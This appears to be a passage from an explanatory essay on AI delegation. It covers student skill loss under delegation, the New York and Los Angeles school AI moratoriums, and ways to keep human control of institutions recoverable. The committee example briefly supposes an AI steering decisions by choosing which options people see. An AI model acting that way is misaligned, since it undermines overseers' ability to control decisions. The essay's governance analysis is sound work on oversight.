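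A ban can have a lasting effect if it takes pupils across a threshold. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a pupil with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30% of her work to an AI of skill 0.5 would eventually lose all her skill. A ban of 0.74 time units would raise her skill to 0.5, and she could then go back to delegating 30% and still master the subject. If the AI's skill were 0.9, she would need a skill above 0.9 before she could safely delegate 30% again, so the ban would have to last at least 15 times as long. Current AI is better than most pupils at most schoolwork, so a one-year ban may be too short. Pupils may still keep some of what they learn during the year, whatever happens to their reliance on AI.

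Beginners are the most vulnerable in these models, which supports New York's focus on younger children. New York's approach also leaves room for older pupils to benefit from AI. Ross (2026) explains in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future* that New York allows tightly controlled trials in high schools, while Los Angeles mainly restricts devices owned by the district. Neither district can control what pupils use at home. If pupils get much of their practice from homework, the bans may miss the delegation that matters most. They would also most disadvantage pupils whose only access to AI was a school laptop, some of whom may have nobody else to explain a problem.

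The evidence doesn't settle whether such bans are a good idea. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review published in November, found 52 studies that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies of pupils' own AI use took place in American schools, where the previous review had found none. Walker, Fesler and colleagues count 1,686 papers in the whole collection, so about 3% could show cause and effect. They describe the March review's results as mixed for pupils and more promising when teachers used AI.

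Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* adds that pupils often produce better work with AI, but the gains frequently disappear, and sometimes reverse, once they lose access. All the models of skill described here predict something like this, so we can't use the finding to choose between them. Nor does it show that a year without AI would leave pupils better off than a year with a well-designed tutor. A school that used a tutor like the hint-giving one in the Turkish experiment would at least keep the help pupils get during practice, without the harm to their exam results.

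The two districts could learn much more by choosing at random when to lift the restrictions in each school. They could then compare how much pupils delegated to AI afterwards and how well they worked without it.

### Keeping human control recoverable

None of these remedies guarantees that people keep a say in how institutions use AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as government, the military and critical infrastructure. They also want researchers to test how AI systems change who makes decisions, and governments and firms to track these changes over many years.

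A minimum level of human participation is most useful as a veto. Suppose AI systems hold three of the five seats on the committee that decides flood claims, so they can outvote the two people. If every majority had to include both people, either of them could block a decision, but they still couldn't pass anything without at least one AI's vote. The rule also wouldn't protect against an AI that chose which options the committee saw, unless people could add their own.

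A law requiring human review could ease the competitive pressure to delegate decisions to AI. If every insurer has to keep human review, customers pay slightly more and no company gains by dropping it. But the law only binds companies in its jurisdiction, and a similar rule is much harder to arrange between countries competing in defence.

The people in those seats also need the skills to make decisions themselves. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. Ruth's company could do this once a year by having staff assess a batch of claims without AI and comparing their speed and accuracy with previous years. The exercise would also give them some practice. If the company used copies of claims it had already settled, no customer would have to wait, and the main cost would be staff time.
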